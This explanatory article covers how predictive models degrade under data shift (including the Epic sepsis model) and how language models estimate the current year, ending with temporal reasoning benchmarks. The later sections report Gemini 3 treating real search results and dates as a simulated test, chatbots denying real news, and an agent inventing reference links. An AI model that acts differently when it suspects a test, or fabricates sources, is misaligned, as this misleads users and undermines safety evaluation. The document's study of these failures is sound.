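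The models got worse over time in 91% of the combinations, but that figure measures how often the error grew, not by how much. The effect of a given increase also depends on how accurate the model was at the start. If the variation in the outcome stays the same, doubling the error reduces the share of variation explained from 90% to 80% in one model, but from 70% to 40% in another. The 32 datasets are also not independent, because a storm or a market crash affects many airports or stocks at once.

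Some models got slowly worse, while others worked well for a year or more and then failed abruptly. In others, the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew, so monitoring only the median would have missed the decline. Some errors rose and fell in a 365-day cycle, even in models that predicted a delay less than an hour ahead. A few models stayed accurate for years. On one dataset, the neural network broke down after about a year, while the linear regression trained on the same cases barely changed.

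A fixed model's expected error depends only on the model and the joint distribution P(X, Y), so it changes only if P(X, Y) changes. Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon from changes in the data therefore can't be strictly right. Choosing the training dates at random spreads the changes over the simulations but does not remove them. The results do show that the same change can affect two models very differently, and that a change too small to see in a plot of the data can still ruin one model's accuracy.

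### From one place to another

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the training and test cases come from different hospitals, cameras, countries, users or periods, or from the same groups in different proportions. In one, a model trained to recognise tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from another. In the satellite data that Wild-Time later used, a model trained on images from all regions correctly classified 55.3% of later images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. This 22.5-point gap is far larger than the four-point gap that Wild-Time found between earlier and later years. Part of it may exist because the African images are harder to classify, but a comparison between regions cannot show whether they are.

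Like Wild-Time, WILDS only includes datasets on which performance fell. Koh and colleagues also list shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including recognising objects from a car in new locations and judging whether product reviews from a later period or another product category are positive.

When it does, the remedy depends on whether the inputs or the correct answers have changed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, estimated how much each contributes, using census and traffic data in tables. They split the loss into three steps:

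1. the change in error from the old place's inputs to inputs that are common in both places, with the old place's answers,
2. the change in error on those shared inputs when the new place's answers replace the old ones,
3. the change in error from the shared inputs to the new place's inputs, with the new place's answers.

Only the second step measures concept shift. The other two measure covariate shift.

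Accuracy fell by more than eight points in 169 of the pairs examined. Concept shift explained more than half of the loss in 87% of these pairs, although the paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs it dominates. In six detailed comparisons between places, it accounted for between 60% of the loss (traffic accidents, from California to Oregon) and all of it (taxi trips, from New York to Bogotá). In the one comparison over time, a model that predicted who had public health insurance lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and concept shift explained only 13% of that loss. One comparison over time is not enough to conclude that time mostly changes inputs while place mostly changes answers.

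Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause much of the concept shift, and one of their examples supports this. A model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 was right for 81.7% of people in California but 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for how well each person speaks English raised the Puerto Rican figure to 79.7% and cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. As with the season in the flu example, the relation between inputs and answers looked different in the two places largely because the records left out something that affected it.

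However, the researchers chose the variable after comparing the two places, which a developer without data from the new place can't do. They also expect concept shift to be weaker in image and language tasks, because a picture or text usually contains most of what someone needs to label it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems, which built a model to warn of sepsis by calculating a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 76% to 83%.

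*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total), of which only 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. In 183 of those 843, the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

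In a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning that hospitals should do first. It said their threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

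The point about the 183 patients is fair, since a warning is most useful when nobody has noticed the problem. The choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC, because AUC covers all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but would miss at least as many patients as before. Tuning is a more serious objection, because the study can't show how well a model adjusted to Michigan's patients would have done.

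Some of the gap between 76–83% and 63% comes from differences in how accuracy was measured, rather than from moving the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as beginning when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores generated after clinicians intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

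The model's accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were taken. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a follow-up with 77,000 adults, which found an AUC of 87% using scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 62% using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than guessing, using only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned to recognise that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

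*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in 2023, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that the Epic model's AUC ranged from 47% to 83% across several outside tests.

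Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was 82%, 85%, 90% and 92%, about as good as the 83% to 86% in Epic's own tests. On the same patients, the first version's AUC was between 65% and 84%. The second version's AUC fell by at most three points when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

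All four sites had retrained the model before using it, so the study doesn't show how well it would do without retraining. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still varied widely. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The test periods covered the first two to 18 months after installation, which is too early to reveal a slow decline.

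The AUC also depends on whether each patient or each prediction counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found that the second version had an AUC of 86% per patient but 62% per prediction. A per-patient test can use the highest score from the whole stay, while a per-prediction test judges every score separately. Comparing a developer's per-patient figure with a hospital's per-prediction figure would suggest a steep decline even if the model worked equally well in both places.

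According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the first, whose training data was by then about ten years old.

### Detecting a change

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs or its errors for changes. It has the inputs immediately, but it can't measure the errors until it learns the correct answers.

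A two-sample test checks whether chance could explain the difference between two sets of inputs. Suppose 20% of the 10,000 patients in the training data were over 65, and 24% of this month's 1,000 patients are. If both groups came from the same population, a gap of four points or more would occur only about three times in 1,000, so the mix of patients has very probably changed. To test many features together, developers can train a classifier to tell old records from new ones.

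A statistically significant difference between two datasets can be too small to matter. With a million records in each, even a gap of 0.2 points would be too large to attribute to chance, but it would hardly affect any model. Testing 100 features separately at the usual 5% level would also produce about five false alarms on average when nothing has changed. Vela and colleagues advise against retraining a model just because the data has changed, since some of their models stayed accurate while the data drifted.

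A model can also fail without triggering an input monitor. If a hospital starts keeping its patients longer, fewer of them may need to return, even though their records at admission look the same as before. P(X) has not changed, so a test on X raises an alarm only as often as it would by chance. Monitoring the model's predictions doesn't help either, because a fixed model gives the same predictions for the same inputs. In practice, the inputs often change along with the answers, which may set off an alarm, but the size of the detected change doesn't show how much accuracy the model has lost. In most of the pairs that Liu and colleagues examined, more than half of the loss was of the kind that an input monitor can't measure.

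An error monitor detects concept shift, but it needs labelled cases and time. Suppose a model was wrong 10% of the time when a hospital installed it. In a batch of 200 cases, chance moves the observed error rate by about two points, so an alarm set three times that far above the original rate goes off above 16%. It would usually miss a true rise to 15%. With 1,000 cases, the threshold falls to about 13% and the alarm would usually catch the rise, but a small clinic might need a year to collect that many. If the model predicts readmission within 15 days, each label also takes at least 15 days to arrive.

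ADWIN, a classical method, automatically adjusts the size of its window of recent results. It looks for a point in the window where the averages before and after differ by more than chance would explain, and if it finds one, it drops the results before that point. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change.

The model's own alerts can distort its measured accuracy. If staff order more cultures and antibiotics because of an alert, more patients may meet a definition of sepsis that relies on those orders, making the model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues say this problem has no standard solution. At their four sites, the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small there.

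### How far back to train

Once a developer decides to retrain, recent cases are the most relevant but also the fewest. A simple example shows the trade-off. A hospital wants to estimate the current share of fever patients who have flu. It has *m* such patients a month, the share changes steadily by *δ* a month, and the hospital averages over the last *n* months. The average case is *n*/2 months old, so the estimate lags behind by *δn*/2. Chance adds a variance of *σ²/(mn)*, where *σ²* is the variance of a single case. The expected squared error is therefore about

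(δn/2)² + σ²/(mn)

The first term grows with the length of the window and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when n³ = 2σ²/(mδ²).

If the share is around 30% and changes by half a percentage point a month, and the hospital sees 100 fever patients a month, the best window is about five and a half months. With 1,000 patients a month, it is about two and a half months, because the hospital needs less time to collect enough cases. If the share changes by only a tenth of a point a month, the best window for the hospital with 100 patients a month is about 16 months.

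Real changes are rarely so steady. A window of five and a half months leaves out half of the seasons, and the formula does not account for winter. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors varied more with the seasons and peaked higher.

Developers also waste recent data when they use the newest cases only to check the model and train it on older ones. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compared training sets that ended at different distances from the test period, keeping the checking and test cases the same. Training on more recent cases improved the results of three methods by 1.62% on average. The method that gained most, at 2.19%, predicts by looking up similar training cases, so it benefits directly from having recent ones.

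A developer can give older cases less weight instead of excluding them with a sharp cut-off. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) estimates such weights from the data and applies them to the last stage of a Wild-Time model. The only Wild-Time dataset it uses is the yearbook photos.

Retraining can make a model lose abilities it had before, and an automatic update can make it worse without anyone noticing. Vela and colleagues report that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for reasons like these.

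### Adapting without correct answers

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use, using only the new inputs, to avoid waiting for labelled cases. A simple version is the correction for label shift, which estimates how common a disease is from the share of positive tests. Two other techniques are common in neural networks.

The first rescales the inputs, or the network's internal values, so that their average and spread match those of the training data. Suppose a new clinic's thermometers read one degree too high. Subtracting the difference between the clinic's average and the training average corrects every reading. But if the thermometers are accurate and the clinic's average is one degree higher because more of its patients have a fever, the same correction hides the fevers. It is impossible to tell from the temperatures alone which has happened.

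The second technique adjusts the model's parameters to make its predictions more confident. It relies on those predictions usually being right, and when they aren't, it reinforces the errors. For example, a model trained in winter might give a summer patient with a fever a 60% chance of flu when the correct figure is 10%. The easiest way to make this prediction more confident is to move it towards 100%. After enough such adjustments, the model may give every patient the same answer with complete confidence.

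A developer also has to decide how strongly to adapt, and needs examples from the new period labelled with correct answers to tell whether a setting helps. Madaan and colleagues raise this objection to Time Vectors, an earlier method for updating language models, which relied on unlabelled text from the future period and used labelled examples from that period to choose its settings.

A developer who can label only a few cases can choose them carefully. Liu and colleagues trained one income model on Californian data and another on Puerto Rican data, then looked for the groups of people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were mainly women over 30 with a degree and a full-time job in fields such as management, finance, law and education. They suggest collecting new data from such a group first, and tried this with 250 people.

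## What year a language model takes it to be

A language model's answers often depend on what year it is now, whereas a sepsis model's risk scores don't, even if the model is ten years out of date. The correct answers to time-sensitive questions, such as "Which phone is the newest?" and "How old is the king?", change with the reference date. If neither the system prompt nor a tool supplies that date, the model has to estimate it from what it learned in training.

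### The best guess without a date

People start using a language model some time after its training data end, because the developer must first finish and test it, and they then keep using it for months or years. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and a promise not to retire the model before 9 June 2027. The first public users therefore came more than four months after the cutoff. If people used the model equally often on every day of that year, the average date of a question would be early December 2026, about ten months after the cutoff. The true average is probably somewhat earlier, since many users switch when a newer model appears, and Anthropic already lists Fable 5 as a legacy model.

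The delay can change which year a model should guess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, Amazon's cloud service has offered the model since 8 September 2026 and will keep it until at least 8 September 2027. About two thirds of that period falls in 2027, so if use is spread evenly, 2027 is the best single guess, even though the training data contain nothing from that year.

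A model could in principle infer the current year, since its training data mention the cutoffs and release dates of earlier models. But pretraining teaches it to predict text that includes nothing from after its cutoff and little from the months just before, which pushes its guess too early.

The newest models have more recent cutoffs but the same problem. Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives March 2026 but states that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, like that of other Gemini 3 models. The year such a model assumes may therefore depend on the subject.

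### The year implied by verb tense

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses verb tense to measure what year a model assumes without asking it. It gives a model the opening "In 1960 there" and records the probability of each possible next word. "Was" and "were" treat 1960 as past, while "is", "are" and "will" treat it as present or future. It repeats this for other years, usually from 1950 to 2050. The tense-implied year is the first one for which the present and future forms are together more probable than the past forms. It groups present and future because English often uses the same form for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

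They tested 13 base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. The models had between one and 20 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2020 and December 2023. The tense-implied year matched the cutoff year for four models, was too early for eight and too late for one. The average error was 0.85 years.

An older method, proposed in *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models. It measures a model's perplexity on versions of the same texts from different months and picks the month whose version the model predicts best. Part of its disadvantage comes from how the two methods were scored. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared only calendar years for the tense method, so a model with a September 2020 cutoff and a tense-implied year of 2020 counted as having no error. Scored the same way, the perplexity method is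 off by about 2.4 years on average.

The two methods also measure different things. For OLMo2-7B, a model with published training data and a December 2023 cutoff, the perplexity method gives September 2018. A 2023 web collection can contain many old copies of the same pages, so this early date may be correct for most of what the model learned from them. Other researchers have measured where a model's knowledge ends by asking it about dated financial facts.

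Adding a month to the prompt, as in "In 2021 May there", reduced the average error only slightly, to nine months. More than half of the total error came from OLMo2-7B, which did not switch tense until January 2029. The other 12 models were off by less than five months on average.

A model can switch tense at about the right year and still give outdated facts. The researchers asked OLMo2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. The answer "PyeongChang" was correct only between 2018 and early 2022. The base models gave an up-to-date answer to only 4% of the prompts, a once correct but outdated answer to 81%, and an answer that was wrong for any year to the remaining 15%.

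The models learn the link between years and tenses during pretraining. OLMo2 is pretrained in two stages, first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs follow "In [year] there" in samples of each collection. The counts imply 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The year implied by the models' use of tense also moved later, from 2021 to 2023 in the one-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the seven-billion-parameter model, and it changed little in post-training.

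### The year a model states

The researchers also asked the models for the year directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. The base models' answers were inconsistent. At the end of pretraining, the smaller OLMo2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the larger one's averaged 2016.

After supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses examples of good answers, both models answered 2023 every time. That was both the year their training data ended and the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

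The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model again on changed examples to separate the effect of the years in the examples from the effect of practice in following instructions. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, the model answered 2223. Practice in following instructions therefore makes the answers consistent, and the years in the examples determine which year the model gives.

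### How the model produces each year

After fine-tuning, the tense-implied year and the stated year are usually close, but van Adrichem and colleagues found that OLMo2-7B produces them in different ways. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. The researchers looked for a single component of these numbers that carries information about tense.

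They ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there", copied the component from the second run into the first, and checked whether the model now predicted a verb that suits 2040. They found such a component in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. Copying a randomly chosen component gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, the share of pairs in which both years call for the same tense. Copying from phrases without a year, such as "In Amsterdam there", mostly failed too.

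Copying from arithmetic problems that contain a number like 1789 worked well in the early layers but not in the late ones. This suggests that the early layers treat any such number as a possible year and later ones distinguish real years from other numbers. The researchers compare the process to recalling facts. The model looks up the tense that goes with a year much as it looks up a country's capital.

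They found no comparable process for the stated year. They switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. Which parts mattered depended on whether the prompt asked for "the current year" or "the date today", and on whether it was a question or a phrase to complete. The largest effect often came from the first word, even when that word had nothing to do with time. These results do not rule out a common process that the method cannot detect.

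### Attempts to change the year

The simplest way for developers to update the year a model assumes is to state the current year in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried "The current year is ..." with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They used a version of OLMo2-1B whose fine-tuning had always included the sentence "The current year is 2023". The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, so the model had learned to use whichever year the sentence contains. The tense-implied year matched in only six cases, or 1.7%. (A table in the same paper gives 94.0% and 2.0%.) Without this fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

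The results for ten other models varied widely:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt (%) | Tense-implied year matches the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma3-1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 1.1 |
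| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 53.3 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Larger models did not consistently do better, and two of the small ones followed the prompt more often in their tense than in the year they stated. The table counts an answer only one year off as a failure, so it doesn't separate near misses from answers that ignored the prompt.

Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years easily changed the year the model stated, but it moved the year implied by the model's use of tense only forwards, and only by a limited amount. Targets of 2029 and 2041 gave tense-implied years of 2029 and 2040. A target of 2223 gave 2022, and with any target before 2020 the tense-implied year stayed at 2020.

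The researchers also edited the parameters directly to change specific associations. One edit made the stated year match all eight targets exactly but left the tense-implied year between 2020 and 2023. Another moved the tense-implied year to within six years of every target, while the stated year remained 2022 or 2023.

Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that no method updates both years at once, which is true over the full range they tested. Most of that range has no practical use, because a chatbot user needs the model to assume a year or two after its cutoff, not 1900 or 2250. For 2029, a target close to the present, the system prompt set both years correctly in OLMo2-1B, and fine-tuning on shifted years put both within a year of the target. A test limited to the five years after the cutoff would be more useful to developers.

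The experiments also don't test whether models with an outdated tense-implied year give worse answers to ordinary questions, such as those about officeholders or recent news. Few users ask a chatbot to complete "In 2021 there", and a model that works through a problem in writing can calculate with the date from its system prompt, whatever tense it would otherwise use.

It does show that asking a model for the year is a poor way to check whether it will use that year elsewhere. A developer who adds the date to a system prompt should instead test the model with questions that depend on the date without mentioning it, such as whether a conference in March is already over.

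### Recent events treated as fiction

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried out Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and could not convince it that the year was 2025. In a post that van Adrichem and colleagues quote, Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Google's *Gemini models* gives the model's cutoff as January 2025, ten months earlier. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model was offline at first, and it accepted the date and apologised once it was connected to the internet. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) notes that other users had similar arguments with language models, for example about who held political office.

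The date a model treats as the present can even be earlier than its cutoff. In September 2025, Simon Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana for key events of December 2024. The response described that month as in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025.

Access to search did not always remove a model's doubt about the year. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War, and it correctly answered Pete Hegseth. But the reasoning summary that Google shows to users described the search results as suspicious because they carried dates from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. Its reasoning on another question described the results as "almost certainly simulated". The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model took this as further evidence that someone was testing it.

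The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a lot of extra reasoning. But when asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered treating the question as a request for predictions. A reader could easily mistake such predictions for news.

The same thing happened in work that required no knowledge of current events. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Gemini 3 editing a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. In its reasoning, the model treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". An editor working on that assumption has little reason to point out factual errors. Mistaking real use for a test also makes safety tests harder to interpret. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its behaviour in real use may depend on whether it treats the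 date in the prompt as plausible.

Other chatbots denied a real event. On the morning of 3 January 2026, the Associated Press reported that the United States had struck Venezuela and said it had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026). Brian Barrett, an editor at *WIRED*, asked several chatbots about it, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes their answers in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google's model got the news right.

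Marcus blames the nature of language models, which remain tied to the time of their training. This explains why ChatGPT's model did not already know about the capture, but not why two other chatbots built on language models got it right the same morning. The products must have differed in whether they looked up the news or in how they used what they found. A few hours later, Marcus found that ChatGPT no longer made the mistake and assumed that OpenAI had patched it, though the search system may just have caught up with the news. Republic World (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok and reported on 5 January that most of them were accurate.

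### How much doubt is reasonable

Some doubt about surprising news is sensible. Users repeat rumours and try to trick models, and people publish forgeries even about real events. For example, EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that widely shared pictures of the capture were fake, although the capture was real.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much evidence a model should need before it accepts news from after its cutoff. Suppose the odds that a particular president has been captured since the cutoff are 1 to 1,000. If a user is ten times as likely to report a capture when it has happened as when it hasn't, the report raises the odds to 1 to 100, and the model should remain sceptical. If a search then finds matching reports from several news agencies, which are 10,000 times as likely if the capture happened, the odds become 100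 to 1, and the model should accept the news.

Suspicion of a test undermines the second step, and even a slight suspicion can keep a model from accepting well-documented news. Suppose the model considers it 1% likely that someone has filled its search results with invented reports of this capture. The reports are then at most about 100 times as likely if the capture is real as if it is not, and the odds rise only to about 1 to 1. More reports would not help, because they all arrive through the same search tool.

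A 1% chance that search results are forged is far too high an estimate for ordinary use, where hardly anyone forges them to test a chatbot. It may be more realistic for training, where developers often use artificial tasks, and models may carry a habit of doubting search results from training into ordinary use. Some users suspect that training against prompt injection is another cause. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, so developers train models to be wary of such text.

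Doubt about the date is harder to justify. A capture is unlikely in any given year, but members of the public always use the model after its cutoff. Something surprising has almost certainly happened since then, even if each particular surprise was unlikely. A model with a January 2025 cutoff should therefore find news from 2026 much less suspicious than Gemini 3 did.

It is less clear how often newer models make these mistakes, because most of the evidence is individual reports. In the forum post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes an agent that put references on a website, all with invented links. The agent explained that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several current, working links. Such reports show that the problem continued into 2026, but they give no error rate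 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Dates in the system prompt

Putting the date in the system prompt is easy and supplies the missing context. The developer tanaikech (2025) found that Gemini replied that it could not know the date when used through Google AI Studio or a Python program, and concluded that it could use a date supplied in the system instruction. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users report that the same model gave the right date in Google's consumer app but kept giving the year as 2024 in AI Studio. One user explains that the app gave the model tools for finding the date and AI Studio did not.

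Models sometimes make mistakes about time even when they are given the date. A user in another thread, *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, found that Gemini still made mistakes in a project with many references to yesterday, today and now, even with the date in the system instruction. Some of these may be errors in calculation rather than the result of missing context, since a model can have the right date and still be wrong about whether 2027 is next year.

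For Gemini 3 Flash, Google recommends a more explicit instruction, which tells the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries and adds "Remember it is 2026 this year". A second recommended sentence gives the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025. The model needs both dates to work out how old its knowledge is. But a developer who copies the first instruction word for word will give the model the wrong year from 1 January 2027, so it's safer to have the software fill in the year from a clock.

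### Web search

Search can supply both the date and the news, but only if the model runs a search, writes a suitable query and accepts the results. A model that assumes nothing has happened may not search. One that assumes the year is 2024 may search for "best laptops 2024" and find pages that seem to confirm the assumption, a problem that Google's instruction about search queries addresses. Gemini 3 often accepted what it found only after long deliberation.

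Google suggests an instruction that tells Gemini 3 Flash to rely only on facts in the text it receives and to ignore its own knowledge. This prevents the model from rejecting a true report because it conflicts with older training data, but the model may also no longer use its knowledge to question false reports. The instruction therefore suits a company's own documents better than search results from the open web.

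### Training for a later present

Developers could also teach a model in advance that it will be out of date. Someone who replied to the February 2026 account of Gemini's behaviour suggested training the model on an explanation that its knowledge will at some point be months old, and that search results will then be about as surprising as the news is to someone returning from long isolation. The same person proposed training several small add-ons to the model for different periods and switching to a new one each month.

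Developers are well placed to write such a description because they know the cutoff and the planned release date. For Claude Fable 5, they could write that the present is at least four months after the cutoff and probably less than a year and a half after it. If the system prompt gives no date, the model could then give a range instead of a single year, or say that it doesn't know.

The experiments on OLMo2-1B suggest that fine-tuning can move a model's assumed year forward, but changing every year in the examples is not a usable method because it also changes the dates of historical events. A six-year shift would put the first Moon landing in 1975. Developers would have to change only what the examples imply about the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether a later assumed year makes a model more willing to accept real news.

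Training a model to expect surprises could make it too trusting. If it learns that strange claims about recent events usually turn out to be true, a user can more easily persuade it of an invented one. To detect this, developers should test it on both real and invented events, with the same dates and equally surprising content, and vary whether reliable sources confirm them. A well-trained model should accept the confirmed events and remain doubtful about the others.

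## Reasoning about dates, order and facts that change

A model that knows today's date can still give a wrong answer about time. It may have to calculate with dates, put events in order, or recall which fact was true on a given date, and some questions require all three. For example, suppose a model is asked who was president of the United States 100 days before 1 March 2021. It has to calculate the date (21 November 2020), place it between the election on 3 November and the inauguration on 20 January, and recall that Donald Trump was president until the inauguration. If it answers "Joe Biden", it could have made the mistake in any of these steps.

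### Calculating across time zones

A flight leaves Tokyo at 10:00 on 5 December and lands in Los Angeles at 03:00 the same day. Subtracting the clock times gives a duration of minus seven hours. The arithmetic is right, but the two times come from different clocks. To compare them, convert both to UTC (Coordinated Universal Time), the standard from which countries count their time zones. Tokyo is nine hours ahead of UTC, and in December Los Angeles is eight hours behind it:

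- departure: 10:00 − 9 hours = 01:00 UTC
- arrival: 03:00 + 8 hours = 11:00 UTC

The flight takes ten hours. A negative duration is obviously wrong, but a traveller might believe the error for the return flight. If that flight leaves Los Angeles at 11:00 on 5 December and lands in Tokyo at 16:00 on 6 December, subtracting the local times gives 29 hours instead of 12. The season also matters, because Los Angeles is seven hours behind UTC in July instead of eight, so the first flight's clock times would then mean nine hours.

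Daylight saving time also removes some local times and repeats others. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) gives the example of adding one minute to 1:59 on the night the clocks go forward, which makes 3:00. When they go back, a time such as 1:30 occurs twice, so a complete answer must give both moments. The researchers built a benchmark, CivilTime-Bench, from cases like these and others involving the international date line and time zones such as Kathmandu's, which is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC.

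On 500 questions written to sound like everyday requests, GPT-5-nano was right 73.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Open models with valid results scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. All the models are small, and the researchers capped answers at 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room to reason through a problem.

A correctly formatted answer is weak evidence that the date is right. On a larger set of computer-generated questions, when the prompt spelled out the rules and the required format, the model Phi-4 gave well-formed answers 97.8% of the time, up from 74.6%, but its share of correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%.

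### "Is 2027 next year?"

In January 2026, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, told users that 2027 was not next year. Futurism (2026) quotes its explanation that 2027 was two years away from "the current year (2026)", that next year was 2028, and that 2027 came after that. The free version of ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with "No", then corrected themselves. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

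Claude correctly gave the date as Thursday, 15 January 2026, in the same answer that denied 2027 was next year, so a missing date does not explain the error. The models probably learned from a lot of text written in 2025, when 2027 was two years away. They also write their answers from beginning to end, so the "No" came before the calculation that contradicted it. ChatGPT and Claude corrected themselves once they had written out the current year. This explanation fits the quoted answers, but they do not prove it.

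A similar mistake can have a different cause. Firstpost's *‘2026 is next year’* (2026) reported on 7 January that AI Overview had given 2026 as next year. That would be a correct calculation from the wrong current year, an error that arises when a model relies on its own estimate of the date. Asking for the current year and the next year together distinguishes a wrong starting year from a wrong calculation.

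### Order and intervals

Many events last for some time, so "before" and "after" are not enough to describe their order. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen listed every way in which two intervals can be related, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, explain:

| Relation of X to Y | Condition | Relation of Y to X |
|---|---|---|
| before | X ends before Y starts | after |
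| meets | X ends at the moment Y starts | met by |
| overlaps | X starts first, Y starts before X ends, and Y ends last | overlapped by |
| starts | both start together and X ends first | started by |
| during | X starts after Y starts and ends before Y ends | contains |
| finishes | both end together and X starts later | finished by |
| equals | both start together and end together | equals |

The six pairs and "equals" make 13 relations, and exactly one of them holds between any two intervals. Two known relations can determine a third. If X is before Y and Y is before Z, then X is before Z. Often, though, they only narrow the possibilities. Suppose a strike ended before an election campaign began, and the campaign fell during a minister's term. The strike may have ended before the term began, ended just as the term began, overlapped its start, started with it, or fallen within it. The other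 eight relations are ruled out because the strike must have ended before the term did.

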